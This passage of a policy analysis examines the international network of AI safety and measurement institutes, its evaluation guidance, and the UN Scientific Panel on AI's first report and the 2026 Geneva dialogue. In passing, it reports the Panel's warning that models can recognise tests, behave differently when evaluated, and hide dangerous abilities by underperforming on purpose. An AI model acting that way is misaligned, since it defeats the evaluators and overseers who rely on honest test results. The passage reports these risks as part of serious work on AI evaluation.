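The Network followed the same trend when it changed the focus of its name from safety to measurement. Its members confirmed the new name in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and Britain became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change mainly as a way to build trust in AI so that more people adopt it. The document uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name.

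The members already had some practice measuring AI systems together. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out joint testing on Meta's Llama 3.1. In 2025 Singapore led a larger exercise that tested the safety of two downloadable models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI model that graded the answers did not always agree with human reviewers. A third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents, which act on a computer instead of only answering questions. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

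In February 2026 the Network published the points on which its members agreed, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight. Evaluators should:

- decide what they want to learn before they start;
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose between measuring a model at its best and measuring it in ordinary use;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
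- describe each test separately;
- write headline findings that non-specialists can follow;
- state how uncertain the results are and whether they would hold in the real world;
- take account of different languages and cultures.

Ten members could agree on these partly because hardly anyone would object to them. Two would still be useful to the UN, because most delegates depend on the headline finding, and a test of safeguards in English is weak evidence of how well they work in Nairobi.

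Members could not agree on whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. They also disagreed about what to test first when money is short, how much to disclose, and how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it. They thought common report templates could be useful but disagreed about how flexible to make them. This disagreement matters for any plan to have national bodies report to the UN Panel in a common format, because ten friendly members have not yet agreed on one.

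The Network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, issued its first detailed guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another AI model) grades the answers. It is written for outside testers who use existing sets of questions, and much of it is about how they can avoid misleading themselves.

For example, the guidance covers "elicitation", the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester may try dozens of wordings of a task before the model does well. Reporting the score on those same questions would overstate the model's ability, because the tester has fitted the wording to them. The guidance therefore suggests using two to five questions to explore, roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the rest to adjust the set-up, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result. NAAIMES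 counts mixing up these three sets among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

Other advice deals with problems specific to AI. A model may look up the answers online, or behave differently when a question suggests it is being tested. The same model can perform worse through one provider than another. Testers should therefore record the provider, the settings and whether the safeguards were on, and compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones. If institutes did this, a member of the UN Panel with conflicting results from Britain and Singapore would have a fair chance of finding out why.

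But the guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave, studies of how much AI helps a person do harm, or the interpretation of results. Tests of agents are also outside its scope, although much of the advice applies to them, so it would only partly cover a test like Britain's Zero Energy cyber range. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In the meantime, some of the institutes have published their own answers to the open questions, which lets each put forward a view without getting nine others to sign it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole products, and France's wrote about priorities.

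### What the narrower focus protects

The Network has stuck to measurement, as the Geneva seismologists did, and this has worked in at least one important respect, because the United States stayed in it. In February 2026 the US administration declined to back the International AI Safety Report, but the same month it let NIST publish the Network's points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. It seems very unlikely that the administration would have allowed this if the title had included the word "safety".

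The protection, however, covers little beyond methods. CAISI had been a standards and measurement body for a full year when the White House told it to stop publishing. A finding that a model can break into a bank is politically sensitive even when it comes from an agency with a technical mandate.

The narrower focus has also made the institutes somewhat less relevant at the UN. Britain's institute has dropped bias from its agenda, the Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and neither addresses the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. Many governments came to the UN to discuss these issues. The UN Panel can cover them using other research, but it will have much less government testing to draw on than it has for cyberattacks.

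Testing in different languages is an exception. Any institute can measure whether a chatbot's safeguards fail in Swahili without taking sides, and the answer matters a great deal to countries outside the Network. The members agree that such tests are needed and have already run some together, but the July guidance has no section on how to do them, which seems a missed opportunity.

### China outside the Network

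The Network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its founding in November 2024. China is not a member, although Chinese companies make some of the most capable downloadable models. One of these, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable downloadable model when it came out, according to CAISI's assessment.

China has a counterpart to the institutes. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, Chinese organisations presented the China AI Safety and Development Association. It links existing universities, laboratories and think tanks rather than being a new government agency with its own testing staff. It is therefore an awkward match for the British institute, though not obviously a worse match than a centre at a Singaporean university.

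The Network never set up a procedure for joining, so it never had to turn China away. Chinese membership would be politically difficult even with such a procedure. The American member's tasks include searching Chinese models for backdoors and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The US government would worry about what a Chinese member might learn, and the Chinese government could fairly ask why it should help a body that officially calls Chinese companies' products adversary systems.

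This hurts both sides. American and British testers can download a Chinese model once it is public, but they have no agreed way to learn what Chinese evaluators found before its release. Chinese officials can dismiss CAISI's findings as a rival's propaganda, and Lutnick's remarks have made that easy. If the Singaporean or Kenyan institute repeated the tests and got the same results, the findings would be harder to dismiss.

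The UN is the main forum where this division does not determine who takes part. China has a vote in the General Assembly and negotiated the founding resolution alongside the Group of 77, and its scientists can be appointed to the UN Panel on the same terms as anyone else's. Chinese and American experts on the Panel can assess the same published test together, in meetings that neither government's institute runs. The United States opposed the Panel when its members came up for a vote in February 2026, but its objection could not keep China out or prevent American scientists from serving.

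## February to July 2026: The UN Panel is appointed and writes its first report

The UN Panel had no members for almost six months after it was created. On 4 February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 people, and on 12 February the General Assembly appointed all of them for three years, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

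More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied, so about one in 65 succeeded. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies carried out an "independent review" of the candidates. The review was independent of governments, but the same three bodies supply staff for the Panel's secretariat, so they helped to choose the experts they now support. The UN lists the selection criteria, including expertise, a mix of disciplines, regional and gender balance, and governments' nominations, but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them, so a rejected applicant from an AI safety institute could not tell whether working for a government had helped or hurt.

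### The vote of 12 February

The United States requested a recorded vote on the list, which the General Assembly approved by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

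The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Later that month Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to SpaceDaily.

This objection to the Panel is weak because the Panel cannot make rules or even recommend them. The United States also seems to object more to the UN's involvement than to shared work on measurement, since that same month it let its standards agency publish the Network's points of agreement on testing. But the vote makes it awkward for staff at the American institute to help the Panel openly. Both Americans on the Panel are university professors.

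Other governments used the meeting to tell the new members what they expected of them:

- Britain made the most practical request. It asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.
- Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, called the Panel's independence essential to its legitimacy.
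- China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, as a "core issue".
- Iran asked that developing countries be heard and receive impartial scientific guidance.
- Ukraine objected to the Russian member, citing his links to Russian institutions and a post at a state-owned bank.

China and Iran were already trying to influence what the Panel would study. Anyone who asked the Panel to be useful was also trying to influence this, though more gently. Ukraine was the only one of the five to object to a particular expert. The Assembly voted on all 40 experts as a single list, so Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39, and it abstained.

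### Who got the seats

None of the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* names an AI safety institute. The closest is Qinghua Lu's, which mentions contributions to "national and international AI safety efforts". Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Yoshua Bengio is connected to the British institute through the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs and whose secretariat the institute helps to run.

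Technology companies are better represented on the Panel. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the business software company Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Andrei Neznamov, the member to whom Ukraine objected, runs part of the AI work at the bank Sberbank, as managing director of "Human-Centric AI". Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Several of the academics have also founded smaller firms, and Jian Wang, who now directs a Chinese research laboratory, founded Alibaba Cloud.

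The Panel has good reason to include some company scientists, since few other people know how developers build and test the most advanced models. Scientists at the British and American institutes also know this, and they have no products to sell. With four members from large American technology firms and none from an institute, the Panel leans slightly too far towards companies, especially as it complains in its own report that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does.

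### Safeguards, staff and donors

The UN gives Panel members the status of "experts on mission", a legal category for people who carry out tasks for the UN without joining its staff. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains that, under this status, each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source, and must follow UN regulations on conduct and accountability.

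The promise goes further than the founding resolution's general commitment to independence, and its phrase "other source" covers companies. But it applies only to instructions, and a scientist who works for a company can know without being told what the company would like the report to say about subjects such as downloadable models.

Three people at the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answer to the Panel on content and wording, and to the university on administrative matters. This is sensible, because whoever drafts a text for 40 busy people has a good deal of influence over it. But they must also keep to the secretariat's timetable and share their drafts with it. The secretariat also includes nine "rapporteurs" from UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN human rights office and two other UN bodies. The note protecting the drafters' independence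 does not cover the rapporteurs, and the report does not describe what they did.

Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates the secretariat, and his office also handles fundraising, logistics and communications. Oweke recalls that governments had wanted the UN's own agencies to be less closely involved than this. The UN does not review the findings, and at the launch Guterres left before the co-chairs took questions. But he had already told governments "do not wait", which is the kind of policy advice the Panel is not allowed to give.

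Two passages in the report suit the UN. In one, the Panel writes that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, may help poorer countries. In the other, it describes a UN platform as a "promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The report has 386 references but gives none for either passage. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the ideas came from the scientists or from the UN staff around them, though both statements are plausible and the members may well believe them.

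The Panel also depends on donations. The secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. Under the resolution, UN support must come from existing resources, which were evidently not enough. A donor that disliked the first report could therefore cause difficulty by not paying for the second. During the negotiations, the G77 had asked for the Panel's funding to be fully transparent to all member states, and the secretariat's list of four donors falls well short of that request.

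The Panel ends its report by saying it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The resolution lets governments give their views up to twice a year but not assign work, so the Panel has offered them more influence than they won in eight months of negotiation. Taking requests could make its reports more relevant, particularly to countries that cannot commission research themselves. But the Panel does not explain how it would choose between competing requests, or whether it could refuse one. If a powerful government asked for a study of farming and nobody asked for one of cyberattacks, the Panel could end up not studying cyberattacks even though nobody had tried to prevent it.

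### A report in three months

The members met for the first time on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel then held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. At the launch briefing, Ressa told reporters that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the UN transcript. The co-chairs took questions from governments in New York on 19 June and published the report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. The report includes figures up to May.

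No IPCC report has been produced nearly this quickly, and the Panel managed it because no government had to approve the text. The haste shows in some errors. The body of the report estimates that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940. The executive summary gives the figure as "over 60%" and the date as 1945, and omits that the estimate is for the United States. The Panel also describes a "1,000% surge" in security fixes to the Firefox browser, but by its own figures they rose from between 20 and 30 a month to 423, an increase of at least 1,300 per cent.

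These are small mistakes that a second edition can correct. They also show that a finding can change when it is summarized, even if no diplomats are involved. The IPCC's authors check each sentence of a summary against the underlying chapters, and the Panel needs someone to do the same.

The need for agreement among 40 people weakened the text more deliberately. Ressa said such a group moves towards the centre because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the minimum that all members agreed on. The report's disclaimer is looser, describing a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. Scientists who thought a risk was more or less serious than the text suggests had nowhere in the report to record that view. The rules of the International AI Safety Report do allow members of its advisory panel to add a dissenting footnote.

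### What the Panel wrote about testing

Independent testing is a main theme of the report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that AI companies design most of their own safety tests and choose much of what outsiders see. Drug and aircraft makers, by contrast, face rigorous assessment by third parties. Without similar assessment of AI, the public has to rely largely on developers' goodwill.

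The Panel then explains why even honest tests can mislead:

- A model may have memorised the answers during training, so a high score may not carry over to similar questions.
- Many tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.
- Some models can recognise a test, and can also deceive. A model could therefore hide a dangerous ability by performing badly on purpose, either because someone told it to or of its own accord.
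- AI agents carry out long tasks with software tools, and methods for judging them are immature, especially when several agents interact.

Its suggested responses include practical tests in simulated environments, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and tracking how systems behave after release. Outsiders can examine the inside of a commercial model only if the developer gives "trusted evaluation organizations" deeper access, and the institutes are obvious candidates for that access.

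The Panel says little about the institutes in its report. It writes that building national and regional AI safety institutes "may help" countries develop expertise. It lists the Network, under a form of its old name, among about a dozen international venues that it considers partial and ad hoc. In the executive summary, it calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic".

That description is fair for most of the world, but less so for Britain and the United States, whose institutes had tested dozens of models by May. The Panel also writes that government experts primarily receive the test data that developers choose to share. Both institutes also run their own tests, however, and they depend on developers more for access to models than for test results.

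The Panel is more definite than the institutes about how to test AI systems. It says evaluators must test the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, "not the model alone". In February, the Network's members had failed to agree on how to test a complete product. The Panel cites a single paper for its position and does not mention this disagreement. Someone from an institute could have warned the Panel that the point was still in dispute.

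At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's job and would politicise the science. He cited the political struggles over IPCC summaries as a reason to keep science and recommendations separate. Even without recommendations, the report makes it fairly clear what the Panel thinks is missing.

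### Tracing the institutes' evidence

None of the report's 386 references lists an AI safety institute as its author. Institute staff may have written some of the papers, but the reference list does not include affiliations, so a delegate could not tell from the report.

The reference closest to the institutes' work is *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*, a 2026 study by Folkerts, Payne and colleagues. Judging by its title, it covers much the same kind of test as the British institute's cyber ranges. The Panel cites it once, together with a second study, as evidence that testers are moving from fixed sets of questions to "dynamic, execution-based environments", and adds that such environments cost more to build than question sets. The Panel does not mention how far the models got in the attacks.

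The sentence is accurate, and the study is a reasonable source for it. But the sentence dilutes the study's findings by leaving out how dangerous the models had become, which readers would have to look up in the study itself.

The Panel does discuss dangerous cyber abilities, in a two-page box about Anthropic's Mythos model. The box describes two flaws the model found, a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system and one in video-processing software that five million automated tests had missed. Its sources for these abilities are Anthropic's own announcement and an article by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and worked with the model. The box leaves out the British institute's April result on a weakly defended network, although that result was public before the Panel's cut-off in May and the institute had no commercial interest in it.

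The Panel warns that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and cites two academic papers. It missed another opportunity by not also citing the Network's 2025 testing exercise in ten languages, which would have been unusually persuasive to a UN audience because several governments ran it.

Lack of time is a more likely reason for leaving out the institutes' work than its format, since the Panel cites company blogs, press releases and news articles freely. Forty people writing a report in six weeks will mostly use what they already know, and none of them lists an institute as an employer. The Panel had also hardly begun to consult outsiders, and it describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts".

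Some of the evidence the Panel needs is not public. The Panel lists how much AI really helps private groups make chemical or biological weapons, and under what conditions, as a gap in knowledge. The British and American institutes study this question but, for good reasons, publish little of the detail. The Panel also excludes chemical and biological risks "to the extent that they concern" the military. Its mandate is therefore narrow on the subject the institutes probably know most about, and it has no agreed way to receive what they know.

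### Bengio's two reports

Institute evidence could also have reached the Panel through the International AI Safety Report. The Panel cites that report at least eight times. Its reference list includes a 2025 update and the 2026 edition, which appears twice under different numbers. The Panel relies on the 2026 edition for some of its most important statements, including that safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. The "evidence dilemma", the idea that governments must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late, comes from the same source. Ressa called this dilemma the report's central tension.

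Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. This overlap makes the two reports less likely to contradict each other by accident, and it meant the Panel could build on a review that had taken much longer than three months. Without that review, the Panel's section on testing would probably have been less substantial.

The disadvantage is that governments may count one judgement twice. A delegate who reads in both reports that developers' goodwill is the main protection might take this for two independent findings, but the Panel cites only the earlier report for it. Pouget and colleagues warned the UN in 2024 not to depend on the scientists' report alone for its knowledge of advanced AI, and on this point the Panel has done so. The two reports also overlap through Gill, who was the UN's nominee on the first report's advisory panel and now coordinates the secretariat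 of the second.

The references also make it hard to trace an institute's result through both reports. The Panel cites the International AI Safety Report without chapter or page numbers, so a reader has to search a long document for the passage that supports a statement, and then look for the original study. Adding those numbers would take the drafters a few hours.

Much of the Panel's report covers farming, health care, schools, children and the world's languages, including several subjects that the 2026 edition of Bengio's other report had dropped to complement the Panel's work. The Panel's report relies on Bengio's other report most in the parts about advanced AI, where governments are most likely to disagree.

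### What the critics got right

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel was asking the public for trust it had not yet earned. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so she was not opposed to the idea.

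They thought it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's findings, as they do through the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The report largely settles this. The members state that they had "full discretion" over the content, and the resolution doesn't require governments to approve it. It is less clear whether the Panel sets its own agenda, because it has offered to accept tasks.

Tucker and colleagues also objected that the Panel had smoothed over disagreement, which is half right. The report does not show where the 40 members disagreed with one another, or how sure they were of each finding. But it does include disputes in the research. For example, young Americans in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse, while Danish data show almost no effect. Its economic forecasts range from productivity gains of under 1 per cent in a decade to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and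 wages fall sharply. The report also has a section on questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence.

At the launch, Bengio told reporters that when economists reach different conclusions, it is typically because they imagine different futures for AI. But in a footnote, the Panel reports that forecasters in one large survey disagreed mostly about how labour markets would respond to a given level of AI progress, rather than how fast AI would advance. Bengio may have been thinking of other evidence. A published account of the Panel's discussions would have shown whether the members had settled the matter.

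Tucker and colleagues complained that the Panel warns against developers' self-assessment and then relies on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as estimates of how quickly the tasks that AI agents can complete are growing longer. This was a poor example, because those estimates come from METR, a research group that evaluates models but does not sell any. The box on Mythos, which relies heavily on Anthropic, would have been a better one. So would the statement that AI developers "are reportedly" using AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, for which the only reference is a blog post by Google's chief executive. Using company data is often unavoidable, but the Panel could have labelled it and, where an institute had tested the same ability, cited the institute's results as well.

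Tucker and colleagues found it hard to see why the Panel gave so much space to advanced AI and catastrophic risks, and so little to the everyday harms of existing systems. They overstate the imbalance, since the report has long passages on discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes, and chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts. But they are right that the Panel does not explain how it chose its topics, beyond writing that it focuses on "some of the most pressing ones".

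The references partly explain the report's priorities. They include work by at least nine of the 40 members, among them Bernhard Schölkopf on why fluent text is often false, Anna Korhonen on neglected languages and Sonia Livingstone on children's rights. Experts can properly cite research in their own field, and the UN picked these members for that research. But a change in the membership would probably change the priorities, so choosing the members is a more powerful way to influence the report than commenting on the text later.

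McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, makes a more basic objection. The Panel describes its mandate as strictly scientific, but McNeil argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity involves political assumptions, in this case that AI should spread quickly to poorer countries. For that, those countries would need chips, cloud services and models from the same few companies whose power the Panel considers a problem.

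The Panel partly anticipates this. It warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services can lose practical control over AI, and McNeil quotes this warning with approval. The Panel also stresses that access alone does not bring benefits. But it suggests that cheap access to companies' models and computing credits may help local developers. Such access would tie those developers to the companies. Although the Panel treats the benefits of adoption as conditional, it does not seriously consider whether some countries might do better to adopt AI more slowly.

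McNeil also faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control of the technology. Governments are responsible for that omission, because they barred the Panel from prescribing policy. But the Panel has weakened this defence by saying in several places what governments need to do. For instance, it calls for "legal incentives" to make companies build safer systems, and describes a move from policing content to regulating the design of online systems as the "most urgent governance shift required". These may be good ideas, but they are effectively policy recommendations. A government that dislikes them can now argue that the Panel has exceeded its mandate, and may use that argument against the scientific findings too.

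### Who can see the experts' interests

Panel members must disclose their interests to the UN, but neither the report nor the members' page includes the declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare this with three other scientific bodies:

| Body | What happens to an expert's declaration |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU | Anyone can look up the individual form in a searchable database |
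| World Health Organization | Members' interests are public before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | The form stays confidential, but a standing committee reviews it |
| UN Panel | The member must submit one, and the report mentions neither publication nor a review committee |

Even in the IPCC's system, the most private of the three, someone is responsible for reading the forms and deciding what to do about them. The Panel has not described a similar arrangement, though it may have one. As Tucker and colleagues point out, disclosure achieves little without rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

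One passage in the report raises a question about conflict of interest. It praises an AI health assistant that reached 93 per cent accuracy in an initial assessment of patients, against 85 per cent for a "comparable foreign solution", but names neither product. It cites an article about an assistant from Sber Health that runs on GigaChat, the language model of Sberbank's group. Neznamov, the Panel member whose possible conflict of interest Ukraine had raised in the General Assembly, holds a senior post at Sberbank. Nothing suggests that he wrote or proposed the passage, and the figure may be correct. But the Panel could have avoided the question by naming the product and stating that he took no part.

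A similar note would help where the Panel reports that an AI tool improved clinical care in Kenya. The Panel cites a study whose first author, Bilal Mateen, is also a member. This is a much milder case, since researchers routinely cite their own work and his name is in the reference. It would still be useful to know who checked the claim.

The European Medicines Agency's model suits the Panel best of the three. The agency's experts judge products that companies want to sell, and several Panel members work for companies whose products the report discusses. The Panel also cites the drug industry as an example of how independent testing should work. The existing resolution doesn't forbid publishing the forms, so no new one would be needed. Members from companies might object to revealing their shareholdings, and some good candidates might decide not to apply. But drug experts face the same requirement,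 and the Panel had 65 applicants for every seat.

Declarations of interest would matter for institute scientists as well, if any join. Their main conflict of interest would be working for an employer with a policy to defend, which a form about shares and consulting fees would not cover. A British or American evaluator on the Panel should also have to disclose which models their institute had tested, and whether any agreement with a developer limited what they could tell the other members. The next opportunity to introduce such rules is before the Panel's second annual report, which is due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

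## July to December 2026: The Geneva dialogue and the proposals to link institutes with the UN

The UN Panel presented its first report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the opening morning of the Global Dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries came to the two-day meeting, as did more than 1,000 companies, campaign groups and other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Many speakers called for independent testing of AI, which is the institutes' main work. But no AI safety institute spoke in its own name in the safety session, and an advance programme, Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists none as speakers in other sessions.

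### Who may speak, and on whose behalf

The founding resolution gave the Dialogue seven topics. The first co-chairs, the UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, led six months of consultations on the meeting, which had four thematic sessions in the end. The United Nations put "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems" in the same session as the "interoperability" of governance, which is the ability of one country's rules and standards to work alongside another's. As a result, the moderators asked mostly about frameworks, standards and methods, and speakers had little reason to mention what anyone's tests had found.

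An institute could take part in several ways, but almost always through somebody else:

| Part of the Dialogue | Who speaks | An institute's way in |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations beforehand | Governments, companies, academics and campaigners, in meetings or in writing | Its own submission, if its government agrees |
| Government plenary | Ministers and other senior representatives | Its minister's speech |
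| The UN Panel's presentation | The Panel's co-chairs and seven other members | Published work that the Panel has used |
| Thematic sessions | Invited panellists, then governments and other organisations in turn | An invitation, or its delegation's turn to speak |
| Summary | The two co-chairs | None |

The timetable gave the UN Panel one hour to present its report and governments three and a half hours for speeches. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, non-government participants had to apply for accreditation, and nobody could attend solely in a personal capacity. Panel members serve only in a personal capacity, so a British evaluator could join the Panel only as an individual but would have to represent an organisation to attend the Dialogue.

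The Dialogue's rule is a reasonable way to limit attendance, but it gives institute scientists no way to voice disagreement with their government at the meeting. An institute inside a ministry would normally attend as part of its national delegation. Singapore's institute, which is based at a university, might be able to register separately as an academic body.

The sessions on safety and on human rights also ran at the same time, which was a problem for small delegations because one person could not attend both. Small delegations have the same problem at IPCC approval sessions.

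Each thematic session was meant to produce ideas "for consideration in the Co-Chairs' summary", according to UN Web TV's *Thematic discussion 3*. Governments do not negotiate that summary, so none of them can veto a sentence, and nobody can insist on including one. At the end of the safety session, the organisers asked people to hand in their top priority on a Post-it note as they left, and promised that the co-chairs would consider the notes.

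### What the Network's members talked about

The safety session had its own two chairs, the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI. Large technology companies founded the Partnership, a non-profit, in 2016. The fullest record of the session is the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript that garbles some names.

Seema Malhotra, a minister in the British Foreign Office, came closest to speaking for an institute. She described the AI Security Institute's work on test methods, safeguards and risk assessment, and told delegates that Britain chaired the Network and helped run the International AI Safety Report. She did not mention any test results. She had only a few minutes, but one sentence about the AI model that had completed the institute's simulated attack in April would have shown delegates why such tests matter.

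Qinghua Lu, the Panel member from Australia's national science agency, praised the Network's joint exercise in testing models in many languages. She said it had produced "a richer evidence base than any single country can produce alone". So at least one Panel member knew the exercise well, although the Panel's report had left it out.

Australia, France and Japan, all members of the Network, also spoke in the safety session, but none mentioned it. Australia said the UN should build on about ten bodies and initiatives that it listed, including the International Organization for Standardization and the African Union's AI strategy. Japan promoted the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers it had launched with the G7.

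The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records statements by other members in that afternoon's plenary. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, spoke of the standard methods for testing generative AI that her government was developing with international standards bodies. Roberto Viola, who runs the European Commission department that contains the AI Office, delivered the EU's statement but did not mention the office's evaluations.

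The American representative, Katie Strickland, told the plenary that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to keep up. She said industry was "intimately aware" of where AI was heading and government was not. Her claim was odd because the US government has its own testing centre, which exists so that officials do not have to take companies' word for what their models can do.

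The most concrete news came from Germany, whose digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced a National AI Safety and Security Institute that would evaluate advanced AI systems, advise the government and join "European and international networks". Germany also helps fund the UN Panel, so it will be paying both for tests and for a body that judges the evidence from them. The Panel should disclose this shared funding if it ever relies on the German institute's work, though the overlap is no reason to suspect anything improper.

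Pakistan was the only government in the safety session to criticise the institutes directly. Its delegate said that a few states and firms were setting the standards for trustworthy AI, partly through "national safety institutes" in which most of the world had no voice. Pakistan wanted the UN to develop safety norms instead, with all countries taking part as equals. The delegate also argued that a country cannot trust what it cannot assess, and that poorer countries would otherwise have to accept assurances they could not check.

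This is a fair description of the Network but a less convincing argument for moving the work to the UN. A vote in the General Assembly would give Pakistan a say over the standards, but Pakistan would still need people and computers to check whether a model met them. The second part of the argument, about the ability to test, is stronger, and the institutes could address it by training evaluators elsewhere and sharing their tools.

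Bogantes made a related point, noting that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. She told the session that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," because the countries with the most computing power also have the most influence over which risks get measured and in which languages.

### Following three findings into the summary

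The co-chairs' summary was out by early September. It reports four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. They allow a rough test of dilution, by following three of the Panel's findings about safety testing from its report through the safety session to those four areas:

| Subject | The Panel's report | The safety session | The summary's areas of convergence |
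|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | AI companies design most of their own safety tests and choose much of what outsiders see | Latvia and France want independent testing, and Finlay's closing remarks include "independent third-party testing" | No mention of testing |
| What to test | The deployed system with its tools and users, "not the model alone" | France asks for evaluation of "AI models" before release; Bogantes, in closing, wants evaluation throughout a system's life | Human rights matter "throughout the AI life cycle", with no mention of testing |
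| Languages | Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data | Bogantes repeats the finding, and Latvia wants tests that reflect linguistic diversity | AI has "linguistic" implications |

Governments did little to weaken these findings. Latvia turned the first into a demand for independent tests of high-risk uses of AI throughout their life cycle. France was less precise, referring to models rather than whole systems, but its call for evaluation before release went further than the Panel was allowed to. Both session chairs included independent evaluation in their closing points.

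The dilution came at the last step, when the co-chairs chose what to present as common ground. The four areas they chose roughly follow the four thematic sessions. They are the promise and effects of AI, unequal access to it, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. The safety session's title included both "safe" and "interoperable", but the co-chairs kept only "interoperable". The summary also records the discussions, so this comparison covers only its headline points, though those are what a busy foreign ministry will read.

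The co-chairs may simply have decided that independent testing was too contested to include. Convergence means what everyone can more or less accept, and the United States had just told the plenary that only voluntary cooperation would work. If so, a short list of disagreements would have been more informative than leaving the subject out. In February, for example, the Network published its members' open questions on testing next to the points on which they agreed.

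Some speakers overstated the report's findings when they repeated them. Bilge Demirköz, a physicist on the UN Panel, told the safety session that governance frameworks are rarely tested and that, when they are, "they're tested by the same companies that are developing them". This seems to combine two separate points from the report. The first, as the Universal Postal Union's speaker summarised it, is that hardly anyone checks whether governance frameworks work in practice. The second is that companies design most of their own safety tests, though institutes also run some. The slip is understandable, since Demirköz had three minutes and a strict moderator, but a delegate who heard only her would conclude that no independent tests existed.

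At a meeting that 163 countries attended, Bogantes cited the Panel for a figure of 118 countries "not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions of AI governance. The number matches the UN advisory body's 2024 count of countries outside seven particular initiatives, but Bogantes presented it as current two years later.

### Complaints about access and follow-up

Geetha Raju, a researcher at an Indian centre for responsible AI, was due to speak in the safety session about reporting AI incidents. A colleague read out the statement for her and explained that she could not get a visa at such short notice. Registration had stayed open until 25 June, eleven days before the meeting, which left little time to get a Swiss visa. Finlay acknowledged the problem in her closing remarks and said that people had to be able to get visas for future meetings.

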